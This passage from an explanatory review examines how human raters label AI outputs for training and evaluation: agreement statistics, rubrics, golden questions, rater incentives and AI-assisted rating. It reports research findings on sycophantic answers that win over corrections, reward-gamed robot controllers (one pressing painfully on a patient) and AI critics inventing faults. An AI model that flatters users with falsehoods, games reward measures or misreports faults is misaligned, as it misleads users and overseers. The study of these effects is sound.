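Raters who fall short get feedback and try again. The five people who coded research papers for *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) went through rounds of feedback until they reached 73% agreement, then coded separate batches. During the real work, a developer can mix in more reference items to check for drift, a gradual change in how a rater applies the guidelines.

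Short qualifying tests don't reliably separate good raters from bad ones. If a rater must match at least eight of ten reference labels to pass, someone who matches 80% in the long run fails about a third of the time, and someone guessing at random between two options passes 5.5% of the time. With three attempts on fresh items, the guesser's chance of passing rises to about 16%. If the items are reused, raters can pass by remembering the answers.

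Drift in one rater's accuracy is even harder to detect. A developer needs about 290 reference items from the earlier period and 290 from the later one to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%.

### Which steps researchers have tested

Training raters with examples has some experimental support. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) compared three kinds of brief training for people telling human-written texts from machine-written ones. All three raised accuracy, but only the overall gain from training with examples was statistically significant. That gain was about 9 percentage points for stories, 6 for recipes and 2 for news, none of them significant on its own. Agreement remained very low, with an alpha of 0.11 or less, and groups that agreed more were not more accurate. The task has known answers, so the result may not carry over to preferences.

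Most of the evidence for clearer guidelines comes from before-and-after comparisons, as with *FactPICO* and HelpSteer2, and so does most of the evidence for meetings to discuss criteria. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 episodes of AI agents at work. On one of three questions, they agreed for only 65.0% of episodes. They held one meeting, revised the guidelines and independently relabelled all 120 episodes on that question. Agreement rose to 74.2%, or 11 more episodes.

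Kappa after the meeting was still only 0.306. Each annotator answered "yes" at least 69% of the time, and the published figures imply that they would agree about 63% of the time by chance. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.595 for the same labels. The increase may not be due to the meeting, since both annotators were seeing the episodes for the second time, and people sometimes agree more after reconsidering their answers on their own.

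*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses a better standard of comparison, the labels of three experts. Seven annotators coded a shared set of items before and after a workshop, and the researchers compared both rounds with the experts' labels. But the annotators seem to have coded the same items twice, so they could have improved by remembering answers agreed on in the workshop. A proper trial would add a control group and test everyone on new items.

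Comparing trained raters with untrained ones is no substitute for a trial of training. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared well-educated in-house raters, who had several rounds of training, with people hired from the general public. On 209 pairs, the two groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time. On the rest, one group saw a tie and the other didn't. The paper doesn't report how often two trained raters agreed with each other, so the 70% may be no lower than agreement within either group. The groups also differed in education, so training may not explain the differences between their verdicts.

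Requalification and checks for drift are sensible precautions, but support for them seems to come only from practice. None of these studies compares raters who had them with raters who did not.

### Choices against scores

The usual argument for asking raters to choose between two answers, rather than score each one, is that people use scales differently. Two raters who think an answer is equally good may score it 3 and 4, but both can say whether they prefer it to another answer.

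Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this with fifteen specialists in Chinese painting. Five experts judged the 50 paintings in each of three categories. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed.

Before scoring, the experts studied reference paintings for each point on the scale, and could look at them again at any time. They still used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each expert's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

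| | Choices | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one expert's ranking and the group's | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Average correlation between two experts' rankings | 0.739 | 0.621 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the same pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total working time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

The correlations in the table favour choices over scores, but the choices drew on more judgements. Each expert scored a painting once per quality but saw it in about 24 comparisons, and a ranking based on 24 judgements should be steadier than one based on a single judgement. The experts had also seen every painting before they began choosing.

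Kappa is a fairer comparison, and more relevant to preference labels, because it measures agreement on one pair at a time. To calculate it for scores, Zhao and colleagues counted the painting with the higher score as the winner and equal scores as a tie. Kappa was still higher for choices than for scores, but by less than 0.07. Some of that gap may come from the five-point scale, which forces experts to give many paintings the same score.

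On a fixed budget, collecting scores might be better than collecting choices. One expert's choices took about 7 hours and produced a ranking that correlated 0.86 with the whole panel's. Three experts' scores took about 1.4 hours in total and produced a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the panel's. These correlations aren't strictly comparable, since each one uses the panel's ranking in the same format, but the scores took only about a fifth of the time.

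Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no advantage in having raters choose between answers rather than score them. They used 720 items from Anthropic's preference data, each with two answers to the same conversation. After an hour's training, 33 computer science students scored the answers from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose the better answer and marked how much better it was. Two students judged each item.

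Weighted kappa was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for the choices, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the first measures agreement about single answers and the second measures agreement about pairs. When the researchers converted the scores into preferences, the kappas were 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for choices. They had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some of the disagreement in both formats probably came from raters' different ideas of what to reward.

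### Why one person can give opposite preferences

In that experiment, a student's scores and choices agreed on only 60% of pairs. They favored opposite answers on about 12%, and on the other 28% one format gave a tie and the other a winner. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had earlier reported that scores and choices disagreed on 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases where only one format gave a tie. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, the formats would disagree 67% of the time by chance.

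Some of these mismatches would occur without any change of format. In the three-day retest described earlier, people gave a different verdict on 32% of pairs when asked the same question again, so raters' ordinary inconsistency may account for most of the 40% in the student experiment. A study could separate this inconsistency from the effect of format by having some raters repeat the original format while others switch.

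Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that format matters more than the items themselves, because students disagreed about different items in each format, with a correlation of only 0.2 between the two patterns of disagreement. But with two raters per item, disagreement is partly luck, so repeating the same format might also have produced a low correlation.

Question format can still cause real reversals, because people may notice different things when they see an answer alone than when they compare two. Suppose a rater would give the long loan answer 9 out of 10 for thoroughness and 5 for accuracy, and the short one 4 and 9. If the rater scores the answers separately and gives thoroughness 70% of the weight, the long answer wins by 7.8 to 5.5. When the rater sees them side by side, he notices that they quote different interest rates and starts to think about accuracy. If he now gives accuracy 70% of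 the weight, the short answer wins by 7.5 to 6.2, even though his scores for each quality are the same.

Bansal and colleagues describe some comparisons in which people gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one. Comparing answers can help raters notice a wrong figure, but it can also draw their attention to a trivial difference, such as headings, that they would otherwise have ignored, so this finding doesn't make choosing the more valid format in general.

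The format of a test can also favour models trained on labels in the same format. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people judged the results by choosing, answers picked by the choice-trained model had an 11.2-point advantage over the original model's, compared with 5.3 points for the score-trained one. When people scored the answers instead, the advantages were 4 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained one. A developer who uses the same format for training and testing may therefore overestimate the improvement.

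### HealthBench and scoring by rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria. The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which tests how AI models handle health conversations. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations.

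Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and take away 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. The grader only has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

Physicians often disagreed even about whether an answer met a specific criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of these pairings.

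Pairs of physicians agreed on whether a criterion was met in about 78% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases, so kappa is roughly 0.38. That is no higher than the 0.43 for experts who chose between whole research reports, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. OpenAI reports a range of 55% to 75% for agreement between physicians, but this seems to be macro F1, which gives the rarer "not met" labels as much weight as the "met" ones.

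Screening out unusual physicians would hardly have reduced disagreement. Differences in leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician graded.

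They attribute 15.8% of the variation to the criterion and 81.8% to noise in individual judgements. This overstates the noise because their model has no term for the case itself, so the 81.8% includes real differences between answers that both physicians recognised. Paired physicians disagreed 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement about the same case accounts for about 62% of the variation (half of 0.22, divided by a total variance of 0.77 × 0.23).

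Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement they found. Graders split on 28.0% of the conversations that other physicians had labelled as lacking context or ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% of those with no uncertainty. Adding the patient's age or symptoms to a prompt may therefore improve agreement more than rewriting the criteria. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and conversations with missing context may be harder in other ways.

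### What a rubric leaves out

Agreement that an answer meets a criterion doesn't establish how much the criterion should count. Suppose every physician agrees that answer A warns about a drug interaction and answer B asks about the patient's kidneys. A wins if the warning is worth 7 points and the question 5, but swapping those values makes B win. A rubric score also leaves out any strength or fault that the rubric's writers didn't list. The 60,896 judgements can't test the weights or the completeness of the list, because physicians only marked whether each criterion was met.

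People who write rubrics separately produce rather different ones. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), graders wrote their own rubrics for open-ended business cases, with the same reference solution for each case. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria. The graders' scores were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time, and for one case they ranged from 0% to 100%. Because each grader used their own rubric, the score differences combine disagreement about what to reward with disagreement about what the answer achieved.

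Sharing a rubric removes only the first kind of disagreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' answers to online research tasks, raters' alpha on single criteria was often well below 0.5, but their total scores were more stable. Adding up the scores averages out some of the noise. It can also hide disagreement, because one rater may give 2 for evidence and 1 for the conclusion while another gives 1 and 2, and both totals are 3. A developer can use the totals to rank answers, but would be training on unreliable labels if each criterion had its own reward.

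*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) traces some of these disagreements to their causes. Two annotators applied rubrics based on the views of the communities concerned. Their agreement varied widely by artifact and was especially low for the guide cane, which blind people use. Some criteria were too vague, which the rubrics' writers could fix, but the annotators' own interpretations also affected how they applied the criteria.

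### Golden questions

A golden question is an item with an agreed answer that a developer hides among ordinary ones to check whether a rater is paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested two versions of these questions on 90 online raters. Each rater saw nine prompts, two of them golden, and judged which of two answers to each was safer. All the raters knew that the task contained a check and that passing it would earn a bonus of half their base pay.

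For 45 raters, the golden questions looked like any others. The other 45 saw a disclosed version, in which a line in the prompt identified the check and specified which response to select. The specified response could be the harmful one, so this version tested whether raters read the prompt rather than whether they could judge safety.

| Golden questions | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Gap |
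|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Disclosed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Accuracy here is the share of the seven ordinary questions on which a rater matched the dataset's existing label. Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden questions are better at identifying good raters. That is plausible, but the gaps differ by only about 4 points. With seven questions per person, chance alone gives each rater's accuracy a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a third of the raters in each group failed, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points.

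The experiment also can't show whether golden questions make raters more careful, because all 90 received them and the same bonus offer.

### Why golden questions are easy and reward conformity

The researchers chose hidden questions on which reward models were most certain, with an estimated probability above 99.99% for one answer. The ordinary questions also had to reach 90%. Other researchers choose check questions by human agreement, which likewise makes them more clear-cut than the rest. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 13 or 14 of 15 annotators had agreed on the check questions for one set of texts, although overall agreement was low to medium.

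There is a good reason to pick easy questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, suppose that a rater judges a share c of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters would pick answer A with probability p, and an expert would pick it with probability q, then the rater matches the expert with probability

1/2 + 2c(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

On a clear pair, where p and q are both 0.95, a careful rater matches the expert about 90% of the time and a rater who guesses at random matches 50% of the time, so a few questions are enough to tell them apart. On a close pair, where p and q are both 0.6, the careful rater matches only 52% of the time, so telling the two apart reliably would take nearly 4,000 such pairs. For three real datasets, the researchers calculate that an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's labels even in the best case.

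But easy questions don't show how well someone judges hard ones. A careful rater might be right on 99% of easy pairs and 75% of hard ones, while a rater who skims might be right on 98% and 55%. Out of 20 easy golden questions, the careful rater would miss 0.2 on average and the skimmer 0.4, a difference too small to notice. Someone who gives the questions to a chatbot would probably pass too.

Golden questions also reward raters for agreeing with whoever set the answers. This is harmless when one answer gives instructions for a crime and the other refuses, but on matters of taste it penalises people with minority views. Raters don't know which questions count towards the bonus, so the safest way to earn it is to guess what most people would choose on every question. The labels then record what raters think is popular. If a reward model chose the golden answers, raters may also learn to reproduce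 its mistakes.

### Paying raters to agree with themselves

Comparing raters with their own earlier labels avoids the problem of minority tastes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose showing each rater some pairs twice and basing part of their pay on how often the two labels match. A careful rater may still change their mind, so the formula includes d, the share of carefully judged pairs on which the rater has no settled preference and in effect guesses:

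P(same label twice) = 1/2 + c(1 − d)/2

If d is 0.1, a rater who is careful on 90% of pairs repeats about 90% of their labels, while one who is careful on 60% repeats 77%. The formula doesn't include raters' tastes, so someone who always prefers short answers scores as well as someone who always prefers long ones.

The method measures care only if d, the share of pairs on which a rater has no settled preference, is small or known. For instance, the 68% repeat rate in the three-day retest could come from people who were careless on 64% of pairs, or from perfectly careful people who had no settled preference on 64%. A developer who assumed d was close to zero would dock careful people's pay for being unsure.

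The researchers compare a bonus for passing a threshold, such as 85 matches out of 100, with pay that rises with every match. A bonus gives raters little reason to do more than they need to. Someone who repeats 90% of their labels would earn it about 96% of the time. Checking more pairs makes the result more predictable, so a calculating rater can aim closer to the threshold. With 400 repeated pairs and a threshold of 340, a rate of 88% would give about the same chance.

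They then calculate how much a developer loses because it can't observe the rater's care directly. With n repeated pairs, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under a bonus and to 1/n when pay rises with every match. Going from 100 to 400 repeats would cut the loss to about 44% of its earlier size under a bonus and to 25% with per-match pay. These results are derived mathematically, assuming raters dislike risk and choose their effort to suit the contract, rather than from a trial with real pay.

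Both contracts fail against a rater with a fixed habit. The formula assumes that careless raters choose at random, but someone who always picks the longer answer repeats 100% of their labels without reading either one. A careful rater with a d of 0.2 repeats only 90% and would earn less whenever pay depends on the number of matches, so a rater who noticed this would have a financial reason to adopt the habit.

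Swapping the positions of the answers on the second showing would catch raters who always choose the one on the left, because they would pick a different answer the second time. It would not catch a preference for longer answers. To detect that, a developer could pair an answer with a copy padded with repetition, or look for raters who pick the longer answer unusually often. Padded copies only help if the developer has thought of the habit in advance, and comparing raters won't reveal a habit they all share.

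## Tests against answers known to be right or wrong

An experimenter can find out what raters miss by giving them answers with known faults. Suppose 20 of 100 answers about loans quote a wrong interest rate. A rater who approves all 100 is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. A good test therefore measures both the share of faulty answers that raters flag and the share of sound answers they flag by mistake (false alarms). Golden questions also have known answers, but developers pick easy ones to check that raters are paying attention, whereas these tests need items that careful people sometimes get wrong.

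### Where the known answers come from

Experimenters have the most control when they plant the errors themselves. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers rather than people, altered research papers so that one statement contradicted another. For example, one paper reported a 2.25-fold speed-up in two places, and the researchers changed one figure to 2.5. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes itself. The text may also contain mistakes that nobody planted, and a rater who finds one will seem to have raised a false alarm. Scoring also takes judgement. In *FLAWS* (2025), another benchmark of planted errors, people checking whether AI systems had identified the errors disagreed on 32 of 285 attempts.

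Researchers can instead ask careful people to label a model's real answers without a time limit. This keeps the errors natural, but the labelers may miss some. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. They found 176 and 154, and their marks overlapped with a score of only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. For *JuICE* (2026), a test of cultural errors, two AI models proposed errors that the human annotators might have missed, and the researchers kept an error only if every human validator accepted it. This makes the list more trustworthy, but a rater who notices a real error gets no credit if any validator rejected it.

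The easiest approach is to give raters questions that already have an answer key, hide the key, and treat the questions as stand-ins for open-ended work. This makes scoring simple, but answering an exam question is a different task from judging an essay.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors people notice. They had models write how-to guides, product descriptions and news summaries under hidden instructions to sound confident or cautious, or with no instruction about tone. Online raters marked each answer for factual errors and could use Google or Wikipedia to check. The researchers then carefully checked about 50 to 60 answers in each style themselves.

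| Style of answer | Factual errors found by the authors | Factual errors marked by raters | Largest share raters could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% | 7.1% | 57% |
| No instruction | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| Confident | 24.6% | 2.2% | 9% |

The last column divides the raters' figure by the authors', which assumes that every error the raters marked was real. That is doubtful for the cautious answers, because raters marked more errors in them than in the ordinary ones, although the authors found fewer. Hedging probably prompted some false alarms. The authors' figures also have a margin of error of about 10 points. But raters marked three times as many errors in cautious answers as in confident ones, a gap too large to be due to chance.

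The way the researchers combined labels made the raters look worse. Four people judged each answer, and an error counted fully only if at least three of them marked it, or as half if two did. If each rater independently notices 30% of errors, this rule records only about 22% of them, because it ignores any error that only one rater marks. Counting every error marked by at least one rater would catch 76% of them but also produce more false alarms.

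Inattention doesn't explain the result. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, although a statement isn't false just because it answers a different prompt. A bad first impression seems to have made raters judge separate qualities more harshly, and a confident tone may make them more lenient.

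### Flattery against correction

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They gave people two answers to a user who held a misconception. One corrected the user and explained the mistake, and the other agreed convincingly. People picked the one that agreed in what the researchers call "a non-negligible fraction" of cases.

To make the flattery as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The experiment therefore shows that a well-crafted falsehood can beat a helpful correction, but not how often ordinary false answers do. Experiments that train models to win approval address how often training produces such well-crafted falsehoods.

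*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked whether raters in three large preference datasets favored answers that validated the user, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate and rewarding it was not a mistake. People may be more susceptible when the flattery is aimed at them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites studies in which users rated flattering answers as better and trusted flattering models more.

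### How raters do with newer models

The models in those two experiments are long out of date. In a newer test, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked 475 online raters whether each was accurate. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of five or six raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine 87.7%.

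*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) scored online raters and GPT-5-mini against hidden answer keys on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI assistants. The raters' majority vote was right on 49.9% of items, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap on 3,957 safety-related items, where a vote of three raters was right on 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%.

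These percentages don't measure raters' general accuracy, because the researchers chose the tasks partly by difficulty. Xu and colleagues looked for tasks on which AI does much better than ordinary people, while Shi and colleagues dropped tasks on which their screening models scored 70% or more. Knowing which items people got wrong is more useful. In the second study, the raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

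Sonnet and the raters also made different kinds of errors. Among the honest messages in one set about insider trading, Sonnet alone wrongly flagged 31 as deceptive, and the raters alone wrongly flagged 2. Sonnet also caught 4 deceptive messages that the raters missed. Replacing the raters with Sonnet would have caught slightly more deception but raised many more false alarms.

### Experts and general readers

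Experts often catch errors that others miss, but on open-ended work they may also have different preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of expert and general readers for literary writing. Writers from leading American graduate programmes and three AI models from 2024 wrote short passages in the style of famous authors. 28 trained writers and 516 general readers with college degrees chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

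| Comparison of writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose AI text from a prompted model | about 27% | about 57% |
| Kappa within the group | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose AI text from a model trained further on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Kappa within the group | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The 27% and 57% are converted from published odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. The researchers describe ratios around 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, which overstates how strongly raters preferred it. Each comparison had one AI text and one human text, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI text. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 are a probability of 27%. The same conversion reproduces the paper's probabilities for the further-trained models.

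Training on general readers' preferences would therefore have pushed a model towards prompted AI prose, while training on writers' preferences would have pushed it away. Hiring more general readers would not have closed the gap, since the average from 516 of them was already fairly precise. Their kappa of 0.08 means that two of them agreed on only about 55% of pairs, so one reader's choice would poorly predict another's.

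*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) has no answer key, so the writers' choices aren't necessarily correct. The writers had also produced the human passages, though nobody judged their own, and may have favoured the conventions they had learned. They preferred AI writing once the models had been trained on an author's complete works, so they weren't simply hostile to it. Writers who discovered that they had preferred AI text began to question their own criteria for good writing.

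*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found similar conflicts across earlier studies and identified two main types of reader. One group, mostly lay readers, valued accessible text and rich language. An expert is usually a better guide than a lay rater when they disagree about a factual claim. To settle a disagreement about style, a developer first has to decide whose taste the model should match.

### When an AI assistant helps the rater

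Developers can try to reduce missed errors by giving raters an AI critique or fact-check, but the benefit depends on what raters see. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues showed separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least certain, where its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
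|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Raters who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed the verdict too readily when it was wrong (over-reliance). Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

Jain and colleagues then let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people, along with evidence. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But the unaided labels came from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the difference. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% with unaided raters from the same pool. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and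 confidence, lowered accuracy.

Raters can also correct fewer of an AI's errors without much change in their average accuracy. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, in random order. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items Sonnet got wrong but rose by 7.3 points on items it got right, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. A second method, in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them itself, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but had a similar effect on corrections.

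That study didn't compare randomized groups, and the assistants had no web search on some factual tasks where it would have helped. Still, the loss of corrections occurred with both assistants. This loss matters especially in RLHF, where an assistant may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. It would then give the rater bad advice on the answers that most need a human check.

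Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on questions where GPT-5-mini was uncertain. Showing raters the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. The researchers call the smaller gain over-reliance, though the raters did no worse than without help.

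Assistance can also change which mistakes raters make. Some of Shi and colleagues' raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Without help, they correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans. With suggested answers, they rejected only 81.2%, though they became better at accepting safe ones. A developer might prefer raters to work without suggested answers in this case, even if the suggestions raised total accuracy.

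Critics that look for faults tend to create the opposite problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain an error. Unaided raters catch 40 of the errors and wrongly flag 45 sound answers. With a critic, they catch 60 but wrongly flag 135, because the critic also lists faults that aren't there. Their overall accuracy falls from 89.5% to 82.5%, even though they catch more errors. According to Jain and colleagues, OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) faced this trade-off between finding more real faults and reporting false ones. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the AI alone.

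People working with an AI can sometimes judge more accurately than the AI alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hadn't responded. Reviewers with AI assistance caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI or unaided people. But the AI was better than unaided people on every requirement, so following it usually helped. Reviewers also had specific requirements to check, unlike a rater choosing between two essays.

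### Do confident raters get more answers right?

If raters knew when they were likely to be wrong, developers could give those labels less weight or ask someone else. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), five annotators used written evidence to predict features of languages in 180 cases, and their accuracy rose steadily with their stated confidence. But these cases were fairly clear, and the annotators agreed closely (kappa of 0.89).

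On harder material, Xu and colleagues assessed raters' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. Majority answers scored 0.253, using the average confidence of the raters who chose them, so that confidence, taken at face value, was no more useful than a constant 50%.

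The researchers then used part of the answer key to replace each stated confidence level with the share of answers at that level that were correct. On the remaining items, the score improved to 0.222. Confident answers were therefore right somewhat more often, but the stated percentages were misleading. Developers can't make this correction on open-ended tasks because it requires known answers, and a correction learned on factual questions might not apply to essays.

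AI assistance can also distort raters' confidence. In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who had Gemini's help reported higher confidence. A system that chose between the human and AI answers by confidence therefore picked these raters' answers more often, but it was 0.5 points less accurate than with unaided raters. That difference could be due to chance.

On open-ended judgements, researchers can often compare confidence only with agreement between raters. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more like a third. They agreed 97% of the time when both gave the highest confidence rating. When the AI judge was one step less confident, its agreement fell to chance, even with confident people. The high agreement may reflect easy cases or a surface similarity that both noticed, and it doesn't establish that either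 was right.

### When the answer key is the wrong standard

A rater who is good at finding a false date may be bad at judging whether advice is kind or an argument is fair. Hidden-key tasks can also reward skills unrelated to judging answers. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, raters marked each of several statements about a culture as true or false. The rules allowed several to be true, but the key had only one true statement for 1,141 of 1,227 questions. When Sonnet marked more than one as true and the raters disagreed with it, the raters were usually right according to the key, so some of their advantage over Sonnet may have come from expecting a single answer.

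The closest stand-in for preference labels in that study was a set of paired chatbot replies, with the original user's preferred reply counted as correct. The raters' majority vote matched the user's preference on 46% of the test items, and Sonnet matched it on 53%. If the only options were the two replies, random guessing would match about 50%. The raters did not see the whole conversation, which may explain part of this result. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that people who can spot a factual error can also tell what a stranger would want.

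The answer key can also contain mistakes. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed cases in which AI models had disagreed with human labels on arguments about the minimum wage. Thirteen of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors were mistakes in the human labels, as were 10 of o3-mini's 35. The review covered only disagreements, so it can't show how often the labels were wrong overall.

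Shi and colleagues required answer keys to be at least 90% accurate. If a key for two-way choices is wrong on 10% of items, a perfect rater scores 90%. A rater who is right 75% of the time scores 70%, as long as the rater's errors are unrelated to the key's. Raters who make the same errors as the key unfairly get credit for them, which is a particular risk when the people who wrote the key have habits similar to the raters'.

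A measurement that looks objective can also be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) used AI-written rewards to train simulated robots, then compared the benchmarks' own scores with ratings of the robots' movements on video. In the walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the available benchmark reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers also wrote simple controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. An experimenter who used the benchmark as the answer key would have counted the raters' correct judgments as errors.

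The only raters were two authors of the paper, but nearly anyone would probably agree with them about the hopping. Their judgments were less reliable on tasks where a robot cares for a patient, because video doesn't show how hard the robot presses. One controller earned a high benchmark score for scratching an itch while pushing on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The raters would have needed a force reading as well as the video to judge that robot properly.

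## Comparisons of what raters say they value with what their choices reward

Raters can judge facts correctly and repeat their choices on a retest, yet reward something they would not endorse. For example, a rater who says length doesn't matter may pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 70% of the time.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes between raters who stand in for the designers and raters who have authority of their own. Whose intention counts depends on which role raters have. If they have their own authority, the question is whether they would endorse the pattern in their choices. Researchers have looked for mismatches between what raters say they value and what their choices reward by studying raters' written reasons, the labels themselves, answers edited to differ in one respect, and ratings that people revise after seeing what the advice led to.

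### Comparing written reasons with choices

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters compare the pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset and explain each choice in writing. The researchers took one explanation per pair, 6,618 in all, and used an AI model to label which of 24 qualities, such as politeness or truthfulness, each one discussed. According to these labels, 90.1% of the explanations discussed at least one quality related to substance, and only 5.9% discussed at least one related to style. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidelines had focused raters on substance.

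Much of the contrast comes from how the researchers grouped the qualities. "Substance" includes being well written (38.0% of explanations), concise (19.7%) and well structured (13.5%), while "style" mostly means tone, such as being friendly, funny or persuasive. At least 38% of the explanations therefore mention something that many people would call style. The researchers also took each explanation from a rater who agreed with the combined verdict, so the analysis leaves out dissenters' reasons.

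In its guidelines, NVIDIA ranked formatting third, after following instructions and correctness, and told raters to prefer the better-formatted answer when the user hadn't asked for a particular format. So a rater who personally dislikes headings but rewards them under these guidelines is doing what NVIDIA intended.

The main problem is that raters can report only the influences they notice, and better categories would not solve it. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers in which both answers contain the same facts but only one has headings. If they would otherwise split evenly but choose the version with headings 70 times, the headings have changed at least 20 choices. But because headings make facts easier to find, raters could honestly explain all 70 choices by saying the answer was "more informative", and a count of their reasons would show no influence of style.

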